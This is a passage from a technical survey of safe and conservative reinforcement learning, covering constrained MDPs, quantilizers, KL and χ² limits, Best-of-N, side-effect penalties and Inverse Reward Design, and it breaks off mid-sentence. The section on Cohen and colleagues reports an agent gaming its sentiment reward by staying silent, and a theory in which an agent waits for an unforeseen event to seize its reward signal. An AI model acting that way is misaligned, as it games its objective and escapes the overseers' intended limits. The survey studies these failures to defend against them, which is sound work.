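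The best policy under an average limit may have to randomise. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5 in which the best policy takes a risky action half of the time, and its average reward and average cost are both 0.5. A classic shield would block the risky action. Sauté RL would also reject it, because it can push an episode's total cost above 0.5 even though the policy's average cost is within the limit.

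Like Sauté RL, ProSh includes a budget in the state, but this budget is for expected future cost. The agent divides it among its possible actions. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget, the shield raises the probability of the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average estimated cost is within the budget. The expected cost then exceeds the starting budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the cost estimates and γ is the discount factor. With Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2. As in offline learning, an optimiser will tend to exploit such errors.

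### Comparisons of the methods

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared six methods on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. The robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit in two tasks, circle within a boundary in two, and reach goals while avoiding hazards in the other two. The cost limit was 5 in the goal tasks and 10 in the others. The counts below are based on their description of the learning curves and exclude violations early in training.

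| Method | Kind of limit | Tasks within the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté | Episode | 6 of 6 | Highest on one speed task, tiny on both goal tasks |
| ProSh | Average, with a budget | 4 of 6 | Mostly similar to or above the other methods, but lower on the goal tasks |
| PID-Lagrangian | Average | 1 of 6 | No consistent gain from its violations |
| TD3-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS | Average | 0 of 6 each | Higher than ProSh on some tasks, lower on others |

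PID-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty weight with a standard feedback controller, and FOCOPS is related to CPO. On the goal tasks, ProSh exceeded the limit slightly, and by less than the other methods with average limits. These methods exceeded even the average limit they were designed to meet, so their failures come from learning and estimation, not only from the weaker definition of safety. Sauté's results on the goal tasks show how much a strict episode limit can reduce reward.

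*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for strict safety. Once its learned model was well calibrated, its shield had no safety violations in any environment. In seven of ten cases, it also earned the highest average reward among the methods that were always safe. But the comparison is uneven in both directions. The shield started with a backup controller and a region known to be safe, which CPO and a Lagrangian method did not have, while an adjustment to the tests made conditions harder for the shield.

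The price can also be hard to tune. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the average return of a Lagrangian method on a large map, with one setting of the cost limit, depended heavily on how fast the price moved:

| Step size of the price update | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return over three runs | 0.607 | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.000 |

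The second and third averages are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the first, probably because the number of runs that learned the task fell from three to two, one and then none. A penalty that rises quickly after early violations can probably make the agent stop attempting the task before it finds a safe way to succeed.

### Safe episodes that offset unsafe ones

With a primal-dual algorithm, the policy often oscillates during training. A high cost raises the penalty weight, and the agent becomes very careful. The weight then falls, and the agent takes risks again. Suppose the limit is 10 and the policies alternate between expected costs of 0 and 20. Over 1,000 episodes, the total excess is zero because each safe episode cancels an unsafe one. Counting only the excess in the unsafe episodes gives 5,000.

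Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call these the weak and the strong measure. For a policy πₖ in episode k,

weak: Σₖ ( C(πₖ) − d ),  strong: Σₖ max( C(πₖ) − d, 0 )

Earlier guarantees for primal-dual algorithms limited only the weak measure and in effect applied to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture is a poor choice for deployment because the agent has to store every policy and pick one at random, and that policy may break the limit badly.

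Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms to the objective. One rewards randomness in the policy, and the other discourages large weights on the constraints (the Lagrange multipliers). With both terms, the problem has a single solution that the updates can converge to. They prove that the strong measure then grows at most on the order of K^0.93 over K episodes. In simulations on small random tasks, the standard algorithm kept breaking the limit, while the new one settled down. A larger learning rate made the standard algorithm's swings faster but not smaller.

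The proven rate is so slow that, ignoring constants, a million episodes reduce the bound on the average violation per episode only to 0.38. The tests used settings chosen by experiment because the theoretical ones would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved the rate to √K, which gives 0.001 in the same calculation. Its algorithm switches the Lagrange multiplier between zero and a fixed high value, depending on whether an optimistic estimate of the cost exceeds the limit. An earlier method by Efroni and colleagues had the same rate but had to solve large linear programs.

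A related problem is to find one final policy that is both good and safe when the agent can evaluate policies exactly. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much computation with the primal-dual method of Müller and colleagues, according to its bound, and about 11 times as much with the best primal-dual method of Lu and colleagues.

None of these algorithms is safe in every episode. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't know that an action is unsafe without trying it. Kitamura and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe by some margin ξ. The agent uses this policy until it is sure enough of the policy's cost, then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those that meet the limit under a pessimistic estimate of cost. With high probability, every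 policy it uses is within the limit. The main term of the bound on its total loss of reward over K episodes grows like √K/ξ, so halving the margin doubles that term.

However, "safe in every episode" here means that each episode's policy has an acceptable expected cost, and the strong measure also uses expected costs. A safe policy in one episode can therefore no longer offset an unsafe policy in another, but a single policy's low-cost outcomes can still offset its high-cost ones. Only a limit on the realised total cost, such as the one in Sauté RL, prevents this.

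### Conservative bandits

The same choice arises in bandit problems where an organisation already has a working policy, the baseline, and wants to try new actions without losing much reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) requires the agent's total expected reward so far to stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) use a stricter form, which applies the same fraction to the expected reward in each round.

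Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round and α is 0.1. Under the cumulative rule, after nine rounds of the baseline the agent may take an action that might earn nothing, because its total of 9 would still be 90% of the baseline's 10. Under the per-round rule, the agent may never take an action that might earn less than 0.9. If the arms were unrelated, it could never try an arm it knew nothing about. Learning is still possible in the linear setting, where the reward depends on an action's features. The agent can make a small change to the baseline action, which alters the reward only slightly, and learn something about other actions from the result.

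The cumulative rule lets the agent offset bad results in later rounds with good results from earlier ones. After following the baseline for 1,000 rounds, it can earn nothing for the next 111 and still satisfy the rule. That may be acceptable to a company that cares about its yearly revenue. It is harder to accept if each round is a different patient, because the patients treated earlier gain nothing when their good results are used to permit bad ones later.

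Even a limit on a single round can apply to an average. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) studies two per-round cost limits, one on the action the agent takes and one on the expected cost of the policy from which it draws that action. As in the ProSh example, the second limit can allow a risky action half the time where the first forbids it.

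## Limits on departing from trusted behaviour

The conservative bandit rules compare an agent's reward with what a baseline policy would have earned, so they protect only against harm that the reward measures. Designers who doubt the reward often limit how far the agent may depart from a trusted policy, such as one that copies what people usually do. If the trusted policy rarely causes harm, an agent that behaves similarly should rarely cause it either.

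In offline learning and robust MDPs, pessimism at every step was the most cautious option. With limits on departures from trusted behaviour, a per-step limit can be less cautious than a limit on the whole episode. If the agent is allowed to depart a little at each step, the departures compound, and by the end of a long episode its behaviour may have almost nothing in common with the trusted policy's.

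### Sampling from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the motivating case of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose objective does not mention market crashes. An agent that searches for the most profitable plan may find one that causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses differently:

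1. It starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans that human traders would make.
2. It ranks the plans by estimated value and keeps the best fraction q, measured by trusted probability.
3. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

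E[cost under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[cost under the trusted distribution]

If one human plan in 10,000 would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 crashes it at most 1% of the time. This bound holds even if every dangerous plan is among the best 1%, so the designer doesn't need to know which plans are dangerous. The quantilizer's distribution has the highest estimated value of all those that satisfy the bound for every possible cost.

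The quantilizer's limit on expected harm depends on costs never being negative. Suppose 1% of human plans do hidden harm worth 1,000 and another 1% do hidden good worth 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the best-looking 1% of plans are exactly the harmful ones, a quantilizer that picks from that 1% does harm worth 1,000 every time.

### Whole plans or single steps

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that samples whole plans makes any sequence of actions at most 10 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If it samples each action separately, a sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, because each action can become 10 times as likely. For example, suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, each of which the trusted policy takes 10% of the time. The trusted policy causes the disaster once in ten billion episodes. Sampling whole plans raises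 this to at most once in a billion, while sampling each action separately can make the disaster certain.

Factors also multiply across steps in nested CVaR, but there they give the imagined adversary more freedom, which makes the agent more cautious. A step-by-step quantilizer gives that freedom to the agent, which makes it less cautious. To hold the total factor over ten steps at 10, the quantilizer would have to keep the best 79% of actions at each step, since 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1.

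Limiting whole plans is wasteful if the steps don't affect one another. Suppose the agent does ten unrelated tasks, each with its own possible harm, and the estimated value of a trusted action in each task is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the best tenth of actions in each task raises the total estimated value by 17.5 on average. Choosing from the best tenth of whole plans raises it by only 5.5, because the standard deviation of the total is only about 3.2. Both methods keep the expected harm within 10 times the trusted level, since a choice in one task can't make another task more dangerous. The case for limiting whole plans therefore depends on early actions changing what later actions can do, or on harm that takes several actions to cause.

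### Quantilization in an MDP

Vanessa Kosoy adapted the idea to MDPs by placing the unknown cost on states. Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and let σ be the trusted policy. An adversary picks a penalty P(s) for each state, which can't be negative and must average at most 1 over the states that σ visits. The agent then maximises its worst-case average of R − ηP, where R is the reward and η sets the weight of the penalty. The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor, so the agent's objective becomes

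E[R under π] − η · max over s of Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)

If π ever visits a state that σ never visits, the ratio is infinite and the policy is ruled out.

Suppose σ spends 90% of its time in state A, 9% in B and 1% in C, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let η be 0.1. If the agent could choose any shares of time, it would spend 90% in B and 10% in C. Each share is 10 times its share under σ, so this is ordinary quantilization with q = 0.1. In a real MDP, the transitions limit which shares are possible, and the best policy may not correspond to the top fraction of any distribution.

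The limit applies to the policy as a whole, but with ordinary discounting some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory, though it may have to randomise. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, whereas an earlier algorithm could only approximate it. Both results depend on the assumption that harm belongs to single states. If harm requires visiting both A and C in one episode, the penalty doesn't account for it unless the state also records where the agent has been.

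### KL divergence

Most work on language models limits KL divergence instead of a ratio. For whole episodes, the divergence of π from a trusted policy μ is

KL(π‖μ) = E_π[ log( π(τ) / μ(τ) ) ]

where π(τ) and μ(τ) are the probabilities of the trajectory τ under the two policies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the chances of the agent's actions and the chances of the world's responses. The responses have the same chances under both policies, so they cancel, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

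KL(π‖μ) = E_π[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ μ(·|sₜ) ) ]

A cap of 0.1 nats at every step therefore allows 10 nats in 100 steps and 100 nats in 1,000.

A limit of 10 nats for the episode stops this growth, but the agent can use all 10 at one step. Making an event certain takes log(1/p) nats, where p is its probability under the trusted policy, so 10 nats are enough for an event with a trusted probability of about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. If the event switches the agent to another way of behaving that the trusted policy would then continue, the rest of the episode adds almost nothing to the total. A limit of 0.1 nats per step would let the agent raise the probability of that event to only about 2% at any one step. A designer who worries about both sudden switches and slow drift therefore needs both limits.

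### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

Designers rarely have the trusted policy itself, only a model that learned to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a chance of one in a thousand because the data can't rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

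Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and some event that has never happened.
2. Another hypothesis predicts the same behaviour until that event, and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. The data cannot distinguish the two.
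3. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator has to give the new hypothesis about a millionth of the old one's weight.
4. The agent can wait for the event and then maximise its reward, at a cost of about 14 nats for the rest of its life.

More training data hardly helps. The simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as taking control of the reward signal, only a tight limit on the agent's total departure from trusted behaviour over its lifetime prevents it.

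They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and also served as the trusted policy, with a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode for departing from it. The agent learned to say nothing, which led to empty replies. A sentiment model scored these as neutral, so the agent reliably received half of the maximum reward. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself gave a high probability to further silence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode.

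It seems unlikely that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a talkative student. So the agents were probably more than 10 nats away from the people in those conversations, while staying within 10 nats of the model. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

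Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, which lowers the divergence per token. Empty responses stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low average per token can therefore look reassuring only because the episode is long. The experiment shows an agent switching to a behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out and that added little divergence. It does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe.

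As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is itself pessimistic. It keeps every hypothesis with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 50% each and another gives them 90% and 10%, the imitator gives them 50% and 10%. The remaining 40% is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, no action gets more than its true probability, so a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. Here, taking a new minimum at each step makes the guarantee hold for the whole episode. The agent sometimes stops to ask, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. Nobody has a practical version, though an ensemble of models might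 approximate one, but only if it covers all the plausible hypotheses.

A learned reference policy can also make the limit too strict. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes imitators that predict almost no variation in behaviour in states far from the demonstrations. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. A difference of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 5,000 nats if it is 0.001. The penalty is then very large in the states where the imitator has the least data, which can make training unstable.

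### χ² limits on whole responses

KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it barely notices a large departure that happens rarely. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, it equals

C(π) = E_π[ π(y) / μ(y) ]

where y is a whole response from a language model. This is a coverage coefficient, and it measures how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on responses from μ, its average error on responses from π is at most √(C(π) · ε²). Penalising C therefore penalises a bound on the reward model's error, which is what pessimism requires.

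A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that samples from equally likely responses has a largest ratio of 10, a C of 10 and a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Policies that meet the same limits can behave very differently. The next table shows the highest probability each limit lets the agent give to a response with a trusted probability of one in a million.

| Limit | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
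| Largest ratio of 10 | 0.00001 |
| C of 10 | 0.003 |
| KL of 2.3 nats | 0.20 |

For χ² too, it matters whether we measure per token or per response. If tokens are chosen independently, their values of C multiply, so even a value of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens comes to about 130 for the whole response.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds such a limit into DPO, the method that trains a model directly on pairs of answers. DPO compares answers by the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y)/μ(y). χPO, the paper's method, uses z + log z instead, a one-line code change. With n labelled pairs and a well-chosen penalty weight β, its loss relative to any policy π* is at most of order √(C(π*)/n), ignoring factors that depend on the range of rewards and the size of the policy class. If C(π*) is unknown, a default β gives a bound that grows with C(π*) instead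 of its square root. When rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under μ. Under χPO's mixed penalty, the factor is of order 11.

Their example has four responses. A familiar one makes up half of the trusted distribution and is worth 0.5. Two rare ones have a probability of 1/(2n) each. One of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data may not show which. The fourth response is also worth 0. Suppose n is 1,000 and the reward model has the values of the two rare responses the wrong way round. With β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time, and χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time. Raising β to 0.14 helps DPO a lot, but it still gives worthless responses about 6% of the time. Slightly more than half of these are the overrated rare response. The rest are the fourth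 response, which DPO still gives because it stays close to the trusted policy.

The experiments used a model with a billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against a baseline, in per cent:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

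At the standard setting in the top row, the difference is within the noise, but a bad setting does much less damage with χPO. This matters most to someone who can't check the results against the true objective.

A designer can also impose the limit without any training. The usual method, Best-of-N, draws N responses from the trusted policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. This makes any response at most N times as likely as under the trusted policy, so N corresponds to 1/q. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the part of the loss due to reward errors can grow like √N · ε. A larger N raises the chance of drawing a good response, but also of drawing one that the reward model overrates. Even with the ideal N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible loss is of order ε. Ignoring constants, these are 0.046 and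 0.01 when ε = 0.01. Best-of-N reaches the better rate if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the trusted one.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of computation from the amount of caution:

1. It draws N responses and scores them with the reward model r̂.
2. It finds the threshold λ for which the weights max(r̂ − λ, 0)/β average 1.
3. It draws new responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one.

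Suppose 99 of 100 responses score 0.5 and one scores 1 by mistake. Best-of-N returns the mistaken one. With β = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism sets the threshold at 0.405 and returns the mistaken one only about 6% of the time. With the right β, its loss is at most of order √C · ε, however many responses are drawn, and no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

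### A budget of departures

Another limit for a whole episode counts how many times the agent departs from the logged behaviour. Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, give the agent a budget of B departures and add the remaining budget b to the state. With μ for the behaviour policy, the value of a state is

V(s, b) = max{ max over a of Q(s, b − 1, a), E_μ[ Q(s, b, a) ] }

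when b is above zero, and E_μ[Q(s, 0, a)] when the budget is spent. The agent either uses one departure to take the best action it can find or follows the data and keeps its budget. Suppose one departure is left. Using it now would add 2 to the return, but half of all episodes later offer a chance to add 5. Waiting is worth 2.5, so the agent follows the data for now. The calculation is the mirror image of "Lightning does not strike twice", where nature had the limited number of deviations.

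Liu and colleagues tested the method, BCOL, on 15 of the D4RL tasks. These are total scores for the better of its two versions and four rivals:

| Method | Nine robot-movement tasks | Six maze tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOL | 746.0 | 396.0 | 1142.0 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 | 1070.4 |
| CQL | 713.0 | 352.9 | 1065.9 |
| RAMBO | 753.1 | 67.0 | 820.1 |
| ARMOR | 788.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

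BCOL had the highest total, but RAMBO and ARMOR, which both learn a model of the environment, did better on the movement tasks. BCOL's other version, built on a different base algorithm, scored 873.3 in total and failed completely on the largest mazes.

On the movement tasks, one departure in an episode of 1,000 steps was enough to match some recent methods, and ten were enough to beat most of them. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that these tasks favour imitation, so the result may reflect the benchmark as much as the method. Performance dropped when they trained the agent with a budget but spread its departures at random over the test episode, so planning how to use the budget was essential.

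The budget is easy to explain to a user, and the agent can't exceed it, but it limits the number of departures, not their size. A single departure may be an action that nobody has ever taken, whose value the learned Q function badly overestimates, and the search for the best action will favour such errors. The method suits tasks in which mistakes build up gradually. Where one wrong action can ruin the episode, a limit on probability ratios gives better protection.

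### What to compare side effects with

A trusted policy gives no direct measure of what the agent does to its surroundings. A side-effect penalty does: it compares the state of the world with a baseline state and charges the agent for the difference. The designer has three common choices of baseline:

- the starting state;
- the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start;
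- the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing, known as the stepwise baseline.

Suppose a robot shares a room with a person and must take a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The robot gets its reward as soon as it removes the vase.

| Baseline | The person eats lunch | The robot has saved the vase | The robot left a tap running, and the room floods later |
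|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Penalty, so the robot may try to save the lunch | No reason to put the vase back | Penalty |
| Inaction from the start | No penalty | Reason to put it back, since it would have broken | Penalty |
| Inaction from the current step | No penalty | No reason to put it back | No penalty for the flood |

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues call the robot's attempt to save the lunch "interference" and its return of the vase to the belt "offsetting". The stepwise baseline avoids both. When the robot considers putting the vase back, the penalty compares the result with a world in which the vase is already safe.

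The stepwise baseline fails to penalise the flood for the same reason. By the time the water overflows, it would do so whether or not the robot acted at that step. A designer can repair this by simulating, when the robot turns on the tap, what would happen with and without that action if the robot then did nothing more. The penalty then applies immediately, but the designer needs a model that predicts the flood. The stepwise baseline also gives the robot no reason to turn the tap off afterwards, whereas a baseline of inaction from the start does. Neither baseline distinguishes harmful offsetting, which undoes the task, from useful offsetting, which repairs damage.

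Doing nothing can be dangerous. If a self-driving car would crash when its controller stops acting, a crash matches the stepwise baseline and incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for this case, such as following the road, but point out that such defaults are hard to define in general.

The penalty also needs a measure of difference. A simple one penalises the agent if it can no longer return to the baseline state. Once the agent has broken one vase it cannot return, so breaking a second adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity. Their measure, relative reachability, counts how many states have become harder to reach than from the baseline. Two vases have four combinations of broken and whole. Breaking one vase puts two of these out of reach and breaking both puts three out of reach, so the second vase adds to the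 penalty.

In preliminary experiments in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), the stepwise baseline with relative reachability avoided interference, offsetting and magnitude insensitivity, while the simpler choices did not. Krakovna and colleagues designed these worlds to expose those faults, so the results confirm the reasoning about incentives but provide little evidence about larger environments. Relative reachability also treats all states as equally important unless someone supplies weights, and it ignores any reward the agent would have to give up to reach them.

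## Uncertain objectives: the worst reward for a step, an episode or a policy

A designer who doubts a reward function can list several that might capture what they want and have the agent do acceptably under all of them, instead of tying the agent to trusted behaviour. The agent must still decide whether to take the worst case for each step, each episode or the whole policy, and that choice can determine whether it acts at all.

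Suppose the agent can carry out a plan with two steps or do nothing, which is worth 0.

| Hypothesis | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −4 | 6 |
| B | −4 | +10 | 6 |

With pessimism per step, the agent counts −4 for each step, values the plan at −8 and rejects it. With pessimism per episode, it compares the plan's total under each hypothesis, values the plan at 6 and acts. The plan can only be worth −8 if B holds at step 1 and A at step 2. If the same hypothesis holds at both steps, the plan is worth exactly 6 under either one.

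The policy level also gives 6 here, because the plan unfolds the same way every time. The episode and policy levels can differ when chance affects the episode, as they did with the two buttons. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, where the first is worth 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and the second is worth the reverse. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss has a policy-level value of 1/2 and an episode-level value of 0.

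If the same choice comes up 100 times with a fresh toss each time, the total reward will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, so the policy-level figure describes it well. If the choice comes up just once, the coin gives only an even chance of getting any reward, whichever hypothesis is true.

### A linear program for the whole policy

With uncertain transitions, the policy-level problem is usually intractable unless the uncertainty set is rectangular. With uncertain rewards and known transitions, the problem is much easier. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the return being linear in the rewards.

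Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. The policy's return under a reward function r is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a). Since μ depends on the policy and the transitions but not on r, averaging two reward functions averages the policy's returns. This doesn't hold for transition probabilities. If an agent earns 1 for getting through two doors that each open with the same unknown probability p, its return is p². The return is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, but at p = 1/2 it is 1/4 rather than 1/2.

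With K reward hypotheses r₁, …, r_K, the best policy-level guarantee is the solution of this linear program:

maximise t over t and μ ≥ 0, subject to

t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) rₖ(s, a) for every hypothesis k

Σₐ μ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) for every state s

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The constraint for each state requires visits to it to come from either the start or an earlier step. The constraints for the hypotheses keep t from exceeding the lowest of the K returns. In the resulting policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ over all actions in s. A task with 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 hypotheses needs 10,001 variables and 1,020 of these constraints, which standard software handles routinely.

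The method does not require rectangularity because it never chooses the worst reward separately for each state. Each hypothesis adds one constraint on the whole policy, regardless of how its rewards in different states are related. The method also extends to infinite sets of reward functions. If the set is defined by linear inequalities, such as limits on each reward and on some sums of rewards, the problem is still a linear program.

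The step level is easier still, since the agent can replace every reward with its lowest value over the hypotheses and solve an ordinary MDP. The episode level can be the hardest of the three. When outcomes are random, the agent must track its running total under every hypothesis, much as a planner for static CVaR tracks the running cost. With three hypotheses and integer totals from 0 to 100, this can require about a million copies of each state.

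Uncertain rewards lose their advantage over uncertain transitions if rewards and transitions are both uncertain and linked. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards may depend on the next state, evaluating even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, although the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular. The expected reward then contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown rewards, so the problem is no longer linear.

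### If the agent can see its rewards

The linear program assumes that the agent learns nothing about the rewards while acting. Suppose the choice between the two actions repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.9. Tossing a coin each time guarantees an expected return of 5. If the agent sees its reward, it can toss a coin once, find out which hypothesis is true, and take the good action from then on. This guarantees an expected return of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

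As with uncertain transitions, the higher guarantee disappears if the set also contains every mixture of the two hypotheses. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed, bounded and convex set of reward functions, a policy that ignores its observations achieves the best guarantee.

Learning can still be useful. Suppose one action pays q and the other 1 − q, for an unknown q between 0 and 1. The agent that keeps tossing coins earns 5 whatever q is. The agent that experiments once and then takes the better action also guarantees 5, and it earns up to 9.5 if q is near 0 or 1. The worst-case criterion ranks the two policies equally, although the second is never worse and usually better. A designer can break the tie with a second criterion, such as the average return.

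In many tasks, the agent can't see the true reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction". For example, a cleaning robot can see the floor, but only its owner knows how much a scratch matters.

### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers the hypotheses from the reward function that the designer wrote. The robot treats this function as evidence about the designer's wishes, gathered in the environment the designer had in mind. If that environment has grass and dirt but no lava, every possible penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, even if it assigns lava a weight of zero.

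Suppose the reward is w·φ, where φ lists the features of a trajectory and w gives their weights. With φ̃ for the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, the probability that the true weights are w is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The factor Z(w) corrects for weights under which everything scores well. Finding it exactly takes too much computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling other rewards the designer might have written or by treating the training behaviour as demonstrations.

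The robot then draws a sample of weights and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions:

- per trajectory, it picks the route whose total is highest under the worst weights in the sample;
- per time step, it scores each state by the worst weights for that state, and adds up the scores.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists these as alternative ways to compute a cautious policy, but they lead to opposite decisions in the two-step example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first compared planning methods to choose one for their main experiment. The per-step version was substantially more robust, so the main results presumably come from it.

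They suspect that the per-step version did better because the sample was too small to represent the robot's uncertainty. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar kinds of ground, and each is dangerous under 10% of the possible weights, independently of the others. A sample of 20 weights has about an 88% chance of including one that marks a given kind as dangerous, but only about a 2% chance of including one that marks all three. The per-step minimum can combine different members of the sample, so it can treat all three as dangerous even when no single member does. More generally, pessimism per step protects against a list of hypotheses that is too short when the truth might match one hypothesis about some steps and another about the rest.

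The tests used a gridworld called Lavaland, where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps added 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of ground, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally did not. When lava looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on another, the first robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

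In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per square. It still largely avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to these numbers. All the methods did much worse when the designer had first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's caution would also make it avoid an unforeseen pot of gold.

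### Where zero lies

Worst-case returns are comparable across hypotheses only if the hypotheses share a zero point. Suppose the agent chooses between actions X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 10 | 8 |
| Hypothesis B | 1 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 |
| Hypothesis B with 20 added | 21 | 22 |
| Worst case after the change | 10 | 8 |

Adding 20 to both scores under B does not change which option scores higher under B, but the agent switches from Y to X because A is now the worst case. Changing a feature's zero point has this effect because it adds a different constant under each set of weights.

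Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure every reward function against a common reference. They compared three:

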